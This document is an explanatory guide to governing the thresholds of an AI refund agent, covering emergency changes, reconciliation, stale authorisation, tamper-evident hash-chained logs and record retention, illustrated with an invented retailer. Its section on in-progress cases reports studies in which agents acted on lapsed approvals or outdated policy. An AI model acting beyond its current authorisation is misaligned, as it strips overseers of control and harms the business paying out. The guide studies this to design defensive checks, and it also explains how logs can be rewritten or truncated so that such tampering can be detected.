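AWS acknowledges the main objection, that heavy approval processes slow routine work and people bypass them in emergencies. Suppose a gang discovers at 2 a.m. on a Saturday that the refund agent will pay £290 for almost any claim about a damaged coat. The engineer on call wants to cut the limit to £50, but the head of customer service is asleep. If the process has no fast route, the engineer must either let the agent keep paying or use an administrator's password that she isn't supposed to have. Most people would want her to use the password, and the retailer would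 then have another unrecorded change.

This is a good argument against requiring advance approval for every change, but not against recording every change. The engineer could use an emergency route that lets her change the setting alone while software writes the log entry. The IRS policy works roughly this way. It reserves emergency changes for serious incidents and threats of significant disruption, and allows expedited approval. Staff must record the change as soon as practicable, link it to the incident, complete any missing assessment afterwards and hold a review.

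An emergency change should also expire. The engineer might choose 24 hours, and the software would schedule the expiry when she makes the change, so nobody has to remember to reverse it. Extending the change should require ordinary approval. If the retailer had set an expiry for its November 2025 sale change, the confidence threshold would have returned to 0.90 automatically on 1 December. Meta would have had to decide whether to extend its "temporary" thresholds of October 2023 well before the ninth week.

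Automatic expiry suits a change that loosens a threshold better than one that tightens it. If the £50 limit expired on Sunday at 2 a.m. while the gang was still active, the agent would start paying £290 claims again. For a tighter limit, the software should alert a manager before the deadline and keep the limit in place until someone decides whether to lift it.

Staff could start to label routine changes as emergencies. The IRS requires reporting on emergency changes, which makes this visible. If a third of the retailer's changes take the emergency route, either people are abusing it or the normal route is too slow, and asking the people who use it will usually show which. At the later review, the approver should judge whether the change was right and whether it was urgent. She should record her approval when she gives it, not backdate it.

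### Comparing the live values with the approved ones

Some changes will still bypass the log, so the organisation has to look for them through reconciliation, which means comparing the deployed settings with the authorised ones and explaining every difference.

Chemical plants and refineries have done this for years with their alarms. An alarm alerts an operator when, say, a pressure passes a limit, so that limit works much like an escalation threshold. The American standard for managing alarms, ISA-18.2, dates from 2009 and led to the international standard IEC 62682 in 2014 (Alford, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, *Applying alarm management*). IEC published the second edition of the international standard, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, in 2022.

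exida's *Alarm System Auditing and Enforcement*, from a consultancy that sells alarm software, explains the procedure. The plant keeps a master alarm database, which lists each approved alarm with its limit, its priority and the reason for it. Software regularly compares this list with the values in the running control system and reports changes that bypassed the plant's approval process. Both standards require such audits.

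One control system that exida describes can also compare the running controller's configuration with the engineers' stored copy. The retailer could similarly compare the limits in the change log, the settings file and the live console. If the log and the file contain £200 but the console contains £300, somebody edited the console directly. If the log contains £200 but the file and the console both contain £300, somebody put an unapproved value in the file and the deployment program copied it to the console.

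How quickly a comparison finds a change depends on how often it runs. If it runs every $T$ hours and an unrecorded change lasts $d$ hours, starting at a random time, then

$$P(\text{found}) = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{T}\right), \qquad \text{average delay for a lasting change} = \frac{T}{2}$$

If the software runs a comparison every 24 hours, it has a 25% chance (6/24) of catching a change that lasts six hours. It finds a change that stays in force after 12 hours on average and 24 at most. The refund agent would handle about 167 cases in 12 hours. Even so, a daily comparison would have found the retailer's £300 limit within a day, rather than the 29 days it took.

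The 25% chance applies only if the change starts at a random time, and people don't work at random times. If the comparison runs at 2 a.m. and staff raise the limit from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. to clear a backlog, it will never detect the change, however often they make it. Running the comparison at a new random time each day fixes the problem. A six-hour change within one day then has a 25% chance of being found whenever it starts, and someone who makes one on five separate days has a 76% chance of being found out at least once ($1 - 0.75^5 \approx 0.76$). The retailer could also run the comparison every hour, since reading a few settings takes almost no time.

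The other approach is to trigger an alert on every edit, however briefly the change lasts. Palo Alto Networks' *AI safeguards were modified* describes one such alert, which a security product generates from Amazon or Microsoft cloud audit logs. A single event is enough to trigger it, but its severity is only "Informational", or "Low" if the modification is unusual, so a busy security team might never open it. The alert also has a five-day deduplication period. If repeated alerts are merged during that period, a second edit on Thursday might not produce a separate alert from Monday's.

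An edit alert can't find a change that produces no edit in the log, or a temporary setting that nobody reversed. A comparison can find the unreversed setting if the change log contains its expiry date.

A third method uses the decision log. If every decision record includes the configuration identifier, software can compare it with the identifier authorised at that time. The refund agent handles about 83 cases in six hours, so an unauthorised change that lasted six hours would almost certainly leave evidence in the log, even if nobody was looking at the console. This works only if the running system computes the identifier from the values it is using.

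| Method | Unrecorded change lasting six hours | Lasting unrecorded change | Temporary change that nobody reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison every 24 hours | 25% chance of finding it | Found after 12 hours on average | Found within 24 hours of its expiry date |
| Comparison every hour | Found | Found after 30 minutes on average | Found within an hour of its expiry date |
| Alert on each edit | Found at once, if the console logs the edit and someone reads the alert | The same | Not found |
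| Identifier in each decision record | Found at the first case | Found at the first case | Found at the first case after its expiry date |

An organisation whose console logs edits should use both alerts and scheduled comparisons, since each catches changes the other misses. AWS recommends the same combination because the comparisons also reveal drift that has built up over months.

The law can allow much longer gaps between comparisons. A US pipeline rule in the eCFR requires operators to identify, at least once a month, safety-related points where someone has suppressed alarms or forced values for longer than maintenance required. They must verify alarm limits at least once a calendar year, with no more than 15 months between checks. A yearly check may suit an instrument that people rarely touch, but if the retailer checked its refund limit every 15 months, the agent could handle 150,000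 cases on the wrong setting.

### What to do with a difference

Some plants let the software restore the approved value automatically, which exida calls enforcement. This shortens the time the system spends on the wrong setting, but it has two dangers for a refund agent. It could undo the on-call engineer's £50 limit during a fraud, so the software has to recognise emergency changes. It could also destroy evidence, because if the software overwrites £300 with £200, the retailer may lose its only proof that the limit was ever £300. Before restoring the approved value, the software should save the value it found, the time, and the last time the values matched, which show roughly when the change took place.

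Someone then has to explain the difference. A limit of £300 that nobody approved might come from an attack, a forgotten experiment or a sensible decision made by phone. If the retailer wants to keep the new value, it should approve that value from that day onwards and leave the earlier period marked as unauthorised in the log.

Reconciliation can't replace the approval route, because by the time the software finds a higher refund limit, the agent has already paid people. *Alarm System Auditing and Enforcement* (2020), a webinar description by the same consultancy, exida, says that auditing can complement the change process but "not make up for" it.

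### Cases already in progress

Even a properly approved change can leave it unclear how to handle cases that have already started. Suppose the retailer lowers the limit from £300 to £200 at noon. The agent approved a £260 refund at 11:58, and the payment system will send the money at 12:05. The agent had permission to approve that refund at 11:58 but would no longer have it at 12:05.

Several papers from 2026 study this problem under names such as "stale authorisation". *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) cites an example from OWASP, a software security organisation. In this example, a purchasing agent gets approval for a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the agent completes the purchase on the old approval.

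In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in three deployed agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, an approval stayed in effect after a later change, such as a tightened policy or a rewritten script.

Telling the agent about the change helps only some of the time. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on tasks in which an approval could lapse midway. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, all five usually took the unauthorised action, even when they could have looked up the change. The payment system should therefore make the final check, because it can refuse a £260 refund regardless of what the agent has been told.

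Shajari solves this by numbering each version of the agent's authority. An order approved under version 41 carries that number, and the system rejects it if version 42 is in force when the order is due to go out. The retailer could do the same with its configuration identifier, but it should compare only the settings that matter to the refund. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) notes that tying an approval to an exact hash of the system's state detects every change but also rejects the approval after many harmless ones.

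*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) distinguishes a strict rule from a flexible one. Under the strict rule, an action goes ahead only if everything the agent relied on is unchanged. Under the flexible rule, the system rechecks the action against the current policy and allows it if it still complies. A £150 refund approved at 11:58 would fail the strict rule because the limit had changed, but pass the flexible one because £150 is below both the old and new limits. The flexible rule seems better for refunds, since most will pass.

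After the system rejects the old action, the customer still needs an answer. In tests reported in *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), agents that acted on a saved copy of the policy broke the current policy in 50% of evaluations. When the policy changed midway, agents that reread it and made a new proposal produced the authorised action in all 120 tests. Systems that started from the outdated proposal produced it in none, whether they blocked the proposal or tried to repair it. The retailer's system should therefore send a blocked £260 refund to a reviewer instead of ending with an error message.

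Cases waiting for a person can also become outdated, because other cases may use up a shared budget while they wait. Peng tested this with 256 competing operations and a budget that had room for only 50. Systems that checked each request separately let through about 80 on average, while Peng's software let through exactly 50. The software can either check a waiting case again before it goes ahead or reserve part of the budget for it.

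A reservation protects a case from other cases, but the retailer still has to decide whether the case should keep the old limit after a policy change. It might keep the old limit for refunds the agent has already promised the customer and apply the new limit to everything else.

The retailer also needs a rule for pending requests when it raises the limit. When the limit rose to £300 at 10:00 UTC on 14 June, requests for £250 were already waiting for staff. The retailer could leave them in the queue or return them to the agent, which might then pay out anywhere from several hundred pounds to many thousands within a minute. Leaving them with staff is safer. The log entry for the change should include whichever rule the retailer chooses, because otherwise a reviewer's decision on a £250 refund that afternoon would look like a fault.

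The decision log needs to show which permission each case used. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the version of the permission that authorised an operation and checking whether anyone has revoked it. For a refund, the retailer should record the version at the decision and again at the payment.

### Changes that the vendor makes

All of these controls are designed for changes the organisation makes itself, but suppliers make changes too. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that a vendor may substitute a new model or switch on new features after a customer has approved the product, and that existing contracts may not require adequate notice. It advises customers to keep each notice with the decision they made after reviewing it.

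A contract should therefore require the vendor to announce changes in advance, with the date and both the old and new values. When a notice arrives, the retailer should log it like any other change, with the vendor as the author and the vendor's date as the effective time. The retailer can't approve a change that the vendor controls, but it can record whether it accepted the change, adjusted its own thresholds or switched the agent off. Until someone has reviewed the change, the approver field should read "none".

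If no notice arrives, the hourly comparison will detect a changed default as long as the retailer included defaults in its baseline. It won't detect a new model served under the same name, though the weekly borderline cases or a sample of refunds might reveal one.

A notice can also fail to reach the people who need it. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another company's system monitors them afterwards, with an alert threshold that depends on the first system's score. The first supplier improves its model under a plan it declared in advance. That update probably isn't a substantial modification, but it changes which patients count as high-risk, and therefore when the second system calls a nurse. The second system's own settings and software haven't changed, and its owner may never see the first supplier's notice. The hospital can guard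 against this by listing the first system's model version among the second system's settings, so that an update to the first prompts a review of both.

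## Keeping the log intact and for long enough

Someone who reads the retailer's change log in March 2026 has to trust that nobody has rewritten it since June 2025. The people with the best reason to rewrite it, such as a manager who approved a limit that lost money, may also have the access to do it. The June 2025 entry must also still exist, and many platforms delete their audit records within six months.

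### What Git does not prove

Git stores a date and an author's name with each commit, or saved version. By default it takes the date from the clock of the computer used to make the commit and the name from that computer's settings, but anyone can change either. A team leader could make a commit in December, date it 14 June and enter the head of customer service as the author. A digital signature on the commit would help to show who made it, but not when.

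People can also rewrite Git's history. Each commit's hash covers the hash of the commit before it, so changing an old commit changes the hash of every later one. But someone with the right permissions can replace the shared history with the new version, and a colleague who downloads it for the first time will see nothing wrong. Hosting services can block these replacements and keep their own record of when each commit arrived, though an administrator can usually turn the block off.

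Old copies may reveal that someone rewrote the repository's history. If the refund agent's decision records contain the commit hash, as the Australian guidance recommends, they will point to commits that no longer exist in the repository. This is decent evidence of tampering, but only if the person who rewrote the history can't also edit the decision log.

### How a hash chain works

A hash chain applies the same idea to a log. Each entry gets a hash that covers both its own text and the hash of the previous entry. If $e_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, and $\|$ means joining two pieces of text, then

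$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value for $h_0$.

The table shows the retailer's change log as a chain, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. Someone then changes 12 May to 9 June in entry 3, so that the agent seems to have run on an unapproved limit for one day instead of 29.

| Entry | Recorded | Content | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
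|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March 2025 | Limit set to at most £200 | 5c1e | 5c1e |
| 2 | 3 March 2025 | Confidence threshold set to at least 0.90 | a07d | a07d |
| 3 | 10 June 2025 | Late entry: limit rose to £300 on 12 May | 93f2 | e418 |
| 4 | 10 June 2025 | Limit restored to £200 | 2b6a | 77c9 |
| 5 | 14 June 2025 | Limit raised to £300 | d85f | 0ab3 |
| 6 | 15 December 2025 | Limit reviewed and kept at £300 | 41e7 | c62d |

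A program that checks the log recomputes each hash in turn. For entry 3 it gets e418, but the log contains 93f2, so it reports a break. If the forger replaces 93f2 with e418, entry 3 passes but entry 4 fails, because its hash, 2b6a, depends on 93f2. She has to replace all four hashes from entry 3 onwards, which changes the last hash of the log from 41e7 to c62d.

The way a log fails its integrity check can help an investigator work out what happened to it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes software that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine and numbers its log entries as well as linking them by hash. The software's checking tool distinguishes a gap in the numbers, a wrong previous hash and an entry that doesn't match its own hash. A gap suggests that somebody deleted an entry, and an entry that doesn't match its own hash suggests that somebody edited it.

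### What the chain's owner can still do

Replacing four hashes takes a computer a fraction of a second, so a plain chain doesn't stop anyone who can write to the whole log. One improvement is to include a secret key $K$ in the calculation. The governance software KYA does this for its evidence log:

$$h_i = H_K(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Someone who can edit the database can no longer produce valid hashes without the key, but the keyholder still can. Quadri concedes that only people with the key can verify KYA's chain, and leaves a version that no single party could forge to future work. The design assumes that the operator is trustworthy, which an insurer or a court may doubt.

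Sharing the key with an auditor doesn't solve this, since anyone who can check this kind of chain can also forge one. With a digital signature, the retailer signs with a private key and the auditor checks with a public one, so the auditor can't forge the log. But the retailer could still rewrite the log and sign it again.

A company also has to keep the key if it wants to verify its log later. If nobody configures a key, KYA generates a random one, holds it only in the running process, and gives a single warning. This lets logging continue during development, but a company that missed the warning in production might be unable to verify its records after a restart.

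Deleting the latest entries is easier still. Suppose the head of customer service wants to hide her approval of the £300 limit. If she deletes entries 5 and 6, the remaining four form a valid chain that ends in 2b6a and gives the limit as £200. She needs no key, and the deletion leaves no gap in the numbering. The unreviewed £280 refund to a fraudster on 14 June would then look like a technical fault. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on software that screens AI-designed genetic sequences, explains that a shortened chain is indistinguishable from a log that was always that short. Its checking tool can therefore check the log against a final hash and entry count kept elsewhere.

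Splitting the log into many chains creates a similar weakness. KYA keeps a separate chain for each run of an agent so that thousands of runs can write at once, but this means someone could delete the entire chain for one refund without breaking a link in any other. A change log has so few entries that it can use a single chain.

### Depositing the latest hash with an outsider

The remedy is to send the latest hash and the number of entries, at fixed intervals, to somebody the organisation doesn't control, who records them with the time of receipt. If the retailer had deposited "6 entries, 41e7" on 15 December 2025, a later log ending in c62d, or one with only four entries, would not match that record, whoever held the key.

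*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several places to deposit a hash. A timestamping service that follows the RFC 3161 standard issues a token stating when it received the hash. Certificate Transparency, a system for website certificates, uses public append-only logs. OpenTimestamps links a hash to a blockchain. The paper favours blockchains, but a retailer with a handful of changes a year could email the hash to its external auditor. Whoever receives the hash learns nothing useful about the refund limit, because the log itself stays with the retailer.

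The recipient must be independent. According to the same paper, a log that only grows may reveal tampering, but if the operator runs it, people still have to trust the operator. *aiAuthZ* suggests cloud storage that blocks changes to a file for a set period, which is a reasonable choice if the retailer's administrators can't lift the block.

KYA doesn't yet do any of this itself. According to Quadri, customers who need several parties to verify the log publish its latest hash to a separate public log.

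The interval determines how much recent history someone can still change. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, recommends a deposit after every privileged action in high-risk settings, but only one per mission for a low-risk simulator. If deposits happen every $T$ hours and an entry arrives at a random time, then

$$\text{average exposure} = \frac{T}{2}, \qquad \text{longest exposure} = T$$

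With a deposit every Monday at 09:00 UTC, someone would have had almost 47 hours to change the retailer's entry of Saturday 14 June at 10:02 without detection. The agent would have handled about 650 cases in that time. A deposit after every entry would have closed this gap at almost no cost.

Daily deposits are useful even when nothing has changed, because they can prove when an entry was added, which Git can't. If the deposit at the end of 13 June has four entries and the one at the end of 14 June has five, somebody must have added entry 5 on 14 June, whatever date its author typed.

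A deposit can't show that the log was complete or true. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a similar logging system, excludes completeness from its goals because the system protects only the events that reach it. Daily deposits throughout May 2025 would have preserved an intact log with no trace of the change on 12 May. Finding that change would still require comparing the log with the live settings. A false reason, like the one in U.S. Bank's minutes, would also survive intact, though its author could not later replace it.

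### Committing to a policy before using it

An organisation may want to prove later what its thresholds were without publishing them at the time. If the retailer announced a £200 limit, fraudsters would claim £199. Tax authorities have the same reason not to disclose how they choose whom to audit.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose that organisations commit to a decision policy in advance and prove later that they applied it. The usual tool is a cryptographic commitment. Before the policy takes effect, the retailer generates a long random number $r$ and publishes

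$$c = H(\text{policy} \,\|\, r)$$

The retailer keeps the policy and the random number $r$ secret. In a later dispute it gives both to the court, which recomputes the hash and compares it with the published hash $c$. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different policy and random number with the same SHA-256 hash, so the retailer can't substitute a stricter policy afterwards.

The long random number prevents anyone from guessing the policy from its hash. Without it, if the policy were a refund limit in whole pounds up to £1,000, anyone could hash all 1,000 possibilities in less than a second and see which one matched.

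Opening the commitment shows which policy the retailer had chosen, but not that the agent followed it. The simplest check is for the court's expert to compare the decision log with the policy. If the limit for refunds without review was £200, an unreviewed refund of £260 would show that the agent had departed from the policy.

The other method is a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. The retailer could attach to each refund a proof that the amount and the confidence score met the committed limits, without revealing the limits. Kroll's research abstract, also called *Accountable Algorithms*, describes a protocol that combines such proofs with commitments, so that outsiders can check that a policy operated validly even if all of it is secret. *Algorithms and the Law* (Desai, 2014) adds that an observer could check the log as the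 system creates it and see that the same policy applied in every case.

Such proofs would probably be fast enough for refunds. Quadri quotes a median of 238 milliseconds to verify a proof in Aegis, a rival governance system, or about 80 seconds a day for the agent's 333 cases. Creating a proof generally takes longer. The proof would cover only the comparison with the limits, and proving that a large language model really produced a score of 0.94 is much harder.

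The retailer could also cheat by publishing two commitments, one to a £200 limit and one to £300, and later opening whichever suited it. Whoever receives the commitments should number them and accept only one for each period.

### Ten years for documents, six months for logs

The EU AI Act sets very different retention periods for two kinds of record. Article 18 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation, quality management documents and declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Article 19 requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months, though other laws, especially data protection law, can change that period. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, as *Record-Keeping*,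 a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, also notes.

Annex IV of the Act includes the provider's changes to the system in the technical documentation, which the provider must keep for ten years, so the provider's changes to a threshold probably belong there too. The history of a threshold can therefore last longer than the records of the decisions made under it.

If a recruitment system goes into service on 2 December 2027 and rejects an applicant on 10 January 2028, the provider and the employer could both delete the log of that decision on 10 July 2028. The provider will have to keep the document that records the cut-off score until December 2037. If the applicant complains in 2029, the provider can therefore still show the cut-off that applied in January 2028, but it may be impossible to find out what she scored.

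The ten years also run from the system's launch, not from the latest change. If the provider changed the threshold in November 2037, its duty under Article 18 to keep the documentation could end a month later. Article 18 binds only providers, so an employer that lowers the threshold on its own settings screen might have to keep the record of that change for only six months, if the change counts as a logged event.

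These duties don't apply yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. It doesn't change the retention periods in Articles 18, 19 and 26.

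Systems already in use before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The owner of an older system has good reason to keep a change log, since they may need to show that its design has not changed significantly.

Six months looks especially short beside the amendment's rules on fines. The EU's AI Office has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a penalty involving a system it supervises. It can order a company to retain documents, but that can't recover logs the company has already lawfully deleted after six months.

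### What the platforms delete by default

Platform audit logs often expire even sooner. AWS CloudTrail records who changed what in an Amazon cloud account. By default, it keeps a separate history for each region of the past 90 days of management events, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*. This history is free and cannot be edited. AWS's *ACCT.07 Deliver CloudTrail logs to a protected S3 bucket* explains that to keep events for longer, a customer has to set up a "trail" that copies them to storage. The default history also leaves out changes to the contents of stored files, so it would not show an edit to a refund limit inside a settings file.

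Salesforce, whose software many companies use for customer service, keeps a Setup Audit Trail of configuration changes. Salesforce Ben's *Setup Audit Trail* notes that the screen shows only the last 20 changes and an export covers 180 days. Older entries are gone. The entries that remain may not include the values that were changed. Gearset, which sells Salesforce tools, gives the example "Modified validation rule" in its *Salesforce Audit Trail and Field History Tracking complete setup guide*, an entry that doesn't show what changed inside the rule.

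The history of changes to a threshold lasts longer if the threshold is stored in an ordinary record field. According to Salesforce's *Field Audit Trail*, the standard field history keeps changes for 18 to 24 months and covers up to 20 fields per type of record. The Field Audit Trail feature keeps changes until somebody deletes them, but an administrator must first define a policy for it.

The table applies these periods to the retailer's change of 14 June 2025. The two EU AI Act periods are included only for comparison, because the Act probably doesn't cover the refund agent.

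| Record | Period | When the change of 14 June 2025 could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail event history | 90 days | 12 September 2025 |
| Salesforce Setup Audit Trail | 180 days | 11 December 2025 |
| Automatic logs under the AI Act | At least six months | 14 December 2025 |
| Salesforce field history | 18–24 months | December 2026 to June 2027 |
| Documentation under the AI Act | Ten years from launch | 3 March 2035 |

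The retailer's insurer asked about the £280 refund in March 2026. By then the record of the change would have expired from both default audit logs, although the £300 limit was still in force and the payment was probably still in the accounts. The retailer should export the entries well before they expire and add each export to its hash chain, because anyone can edit an exported spreadsheet.

### Choosing a period

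Retention rules usually count from the date of the entry, which is wrong for a setting that stays in force. The entry has to outlast the last decision made under it. If a setting stops applying at $t_{\text{end}}$ and people have a period $L$ to bring a claim, the organisation should keep the entry until at least

$$t_{\text{end}} + L$$

Most contract claims in England must be brought within six years. If the £300 limit stays in force until 1 June 2027, the retailer needs the entry of 14 June 2025 until June 2033, but a rule that deletes entries after six years would remove it in June 2031. If a dispute has begun by the time the entry is due for deletion, the retailer should keep the entry until the dispute ends.

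The change log is easy to keep this long because it is small and contains little personal data beyond staff names. The decision log is harder because it holds customers' messages and details, which data protection law may require the retailer to delete. *aiAuthZ* describes software that offers a good compromise by erasing the encrypted contents of old entries but keeping the entries themselves. The chain still verifies because the hashes cover a fingerprint of the contents, not the encrypted text. The retailer could erase a customer's message about a coat and keep the amount, the score, the outcome and the configuration identifier.

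The retailer also has to keep the keys, the random numbers used in any commitments, and the full settings that each identifier refers to, because a reader needs them to make sense of the log.

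## Reconstructing what was authorised at a given moment

In the invented example, an auditor at the retailer is checking old refunds in late February 2026 and finds one for £280 that the agent paid without review on 9 December 2025, at a confidence of 0.84. She wants to know whether the agent was authorised to pay it.

The table gives the agent's full history up to that point.

| Date (UTC) | What happened (invented) | Change log |
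|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | The agent starts with a limit of at most £200 and a threshold of at least 0.90 | Entries 1 and 2, same day |
| 12 May 2025 | The team leader raises the limit to £300 after a phone call on 9 May | Nothing until entry 3, on 10 June |
| 10 June 2025 | A colleague restores the £200 limit | Entry 4, same day |
| 14 June 2025, 10:00 | The limit rises to £300 with proper approval | Entry 5, at 10:02 |
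| 28 November 2025, 18:40 | The team leader lowers the confidence threshold to 0.80 in the console | Nothing until entry 7 |
| 9 December 2025, 14:12 | The agent pays the £280 refund at 0.84 | No setting changed |
| 15 December 2025 | The head of customer service reviews the limit and keeps it at £300 | Entry 6, same day |
| 20 January 2026 | She approves the 0.80 threshold, with effect from 28 November | Entry 7, same day |
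| 2 February 2026 | The threshold returns to 0.90 | Entry 8, same day |

The auditor works through six steps:

1. Fix the moment of the decision and its time zone.
2. Find the setting that was authorised for that moment.
3. Find the setting the system was running, using evidence that doesn't come from the change log.
4. Compare both settings with the record of the decision.
5. Check that the approver had the authority to approve the setting.
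6. State the finding and how certain each part of it is.

### Fixing the moment

Consoles, payment systems and emails often use different time zones, so the auditor converts every time to UTC before comparing them. The limit rose from £200 to £300 at 10:00 UTC on 14 June, which was 11:00 in Britain. A £250 refund recorded at "10:30" that day was within the limit if the time is in UTC, but over it if the time is British, because the agent then paid it at 09:30 UTC.

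She also has to choose between the time of the decision and the time of the payment. The agent approved the December refund at 14:12 and the payment system sent the money at 14:20. No setting changed in between, so either time gives the same settings. British time is the same as UTC in December, so the times don't need converting.

### Asking the log two questions

The auditor needs two dates to look up the authorised threshold. One is the date of the decision, $d$. The other is the date $k$ on which somebody consults the log, because the log had fewer entries in December than it has in February. The authorised setting is

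$$A(d, k) = \text{the value in the approved entry with the latest } t_e, \text{ where } t_e \le d \text{ and } t_r \le k$$

Here $t_e$ is an entry's effective time and $t_r$ its recorded time. Two entries matter for the confidence threshold on 9 December:

| Entry | Threshold | Effective time | Approval time | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | At least 0.90 | 3 March 2025 | 3 March 2025 | 3 March 2025 |
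| 7 | At least 0.80 | 28 November 2025, 18:40 | 20 January 2026, 11:15 | 20 January 2026, 11:20 |

In SQL, a common language for searching databases, the query for what the log showed at the moment of payment is:

```sql
SELECT new_value
FROM change_log
WHERE setting = 'confidence_threshold'
  AND approver IS NOT NULL
  AND effective_time <= '2025-12-09 14:12'
  AND recorded_time  <= '2025-12-09 14:12'
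ORDER BY effective_time DESC, recorded_time DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

Entry 7 fails the condition on recorded time, so the query returns 0.90. The auditor then changes the date in that condition to 28 February 2026 and leaves the effective time unchanged. Entry 7 now meets the condition, and the query returns 0.80. The same two queries for the money limit both return £300.

If the log contains corrections, the query also has to leave out any entry that somebody had corrected by date $k$.

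All of this depends on the recorded times being genuine. Suppose the retailer sent the log's latest hash to its external auditor on 15 December, when the log had six entries. If entry 7 is dated 9 December, that date must be wrong, because the entry was added after the hash was sent.

### Finding the deployed setting

The retailer's console keeps no history, but since June each decision record has included an identifier that the running agent computes from its settings. The approved settings have the identifier b80e6a35. The record of the December refund has 4ad6720e, so the agent was running on settings that nobody had approved by then.

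The identifier alone doesn't show which setting changed, but the auditor can test guesses. She takes the approved settings, replaces the threshold of 0.90 with each value from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, and hashes all 101 versions. The version with 0.80 produces the hash in the refund's record. This shows that the threshold was 0.80 and that every other setting covered by the identifier was the same as in June. If no version had matched, she would have suspected a change to a different setting, or to more than one.

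The identifiers also show when the change happened. The last case with the old identifier was at 18:39 on 28 November and the first with the new one was at 18:41, which is consistent with the time of 18:40 in entry 7.

An organisation without identifiers can use saved readings of the live settings, the deployment program's records or a backup from the right week. Entry 7 is weaker evidence of what the agent was running, because people wrote it eight weeks later and had an interest in how the change looked. The refund shows only that the threshold was 0.84 or lower (see "Estimating a threshold when the record is missing").

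### Matching the decision and checking the approver

The amount was within the £300 limit. The score of 0.84 met the deployed threshold of 0.80 but not the 0.90 in the log that day. The auditor should also check the agent's other rules. If the customer had called the item a gift, the prompt would have required the agent to ask a colleague, and the payment would have been wrong at any threshold. The customer had not done so, and the account was not under fraud review.

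Helen Marsh, the head of customer service, approved entry 7. Under version 4 of the refund policy, which was in force in both November and January, she could set the confidence threshold at 0.80 or higher. The value was therefore within her authority. The policy doesn't cover approving a change after it has taken effect, so her authority over the eight weeks before her approval is less certain.

Approvers' authority matters in financial audits too. *AS 2201* is the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing a listed company's controls over financial reporting. Under its definitions, a well-designed control is still deficient if the person who performs it lacks the necessary authority.

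### Why the finding has three parts

The answer depends on which setting the auditor compares with the refund.

| Setting used | Threshold | Could the agent pay £280 at 0.84? |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed on 9 December | 0.80 | Yes |
| Authorised, according to the log on 9 December | 0.90 | No, a person had to review it |
| Authorised, according to the log since 20 January | 0.80 | Yes |

A finding that gave only the deployed setting would make the payment look normal. A finding that gave only the log as it stood in December would be right, but a manager who looked up the threshold in March would get 0.80 and might think the auditor had made a mistake. A finding that gave only the current log would not show that the agent had run for 53 days on a threshold no authorised person had agreed to.

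People also need the parts for different purposes. An engineer checking whether the software malfunctioned (it did not) needs the deployed setting. The manager responsible for the approval process needs the log as it stood that day. The finance team, which must decide whether the retailer stands by the payment, needs the January approval.

The auditor might write:

At 14:12 UTC on 9 December 2025 the refund agent paid £280 without review, at a confidence of 0.84. The live threshold was 0.80, which allowed the payment. The approved threshold in the log that day was 0.90, so a person should have reviewed the case. On 20 January 2026 the head of customer service approved the 0.80 threshold with effect from 28 November 2025.

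She can be very sure of the deployed threshold, because the hashes match, and of the state of the log, because an outsider held its hash. She is much less sure why the change lasted so long. The team leader says she meant to reverse it on 1 December and forgot, which is plausible but depends on her memory.

"Cannot be determined" is also a proper finding. When a company restricts what its auditor can examine, *AS 2201* requires the auditor to withdraw or decline to give an opinion. Likewise, if the retailer had no identifiers, readings or backups, its auditor should say that she doesn't know the deployed threshold, rather than assume it matched the approved one.

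The refund may have been fair and still have bypassed a review that the retailer had committed to carrying out. Similarly, according to the PCAOB, an auditor can't infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts.

### Should retroactive approval count?

The auditor should first check whether the approval itself was late or only its log entry, by replacing the recorded time in her query with the approval time. For the December refund, the query still returns 0.90, because nobody with authority had agreed to 0.80 by then. For a £260 refund in late May 2025, the result changes from £200 to £300, because the head of customer service had agreed to £300 by phone on 9 May and only the log entry was late.

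The May approval is a record-keeping failure, while the January approval is truly retroactive. Because people enter the approval time themselves, an early time needs supporting evidence, such as a dated email. Otherwise, anyone who forgot to ask for permission could claim to have received it by phone.

The retailer has good reasons to honour retroactive approval. Someone sometimes has to act before the approver is available, and the retailer would look foolish if it treated an engineer's sensible change at 2 a.m. as unauthorised for ever. Similarly, in law, a company can usually ratify a contract that an employee made without authority, and the contract then binds the company as if the employee had had authority all along. Late approval also puts a senior person's name to the decision. If the retailer never accepted late approvals, staff would be tempted to backdate them, which would be worse.

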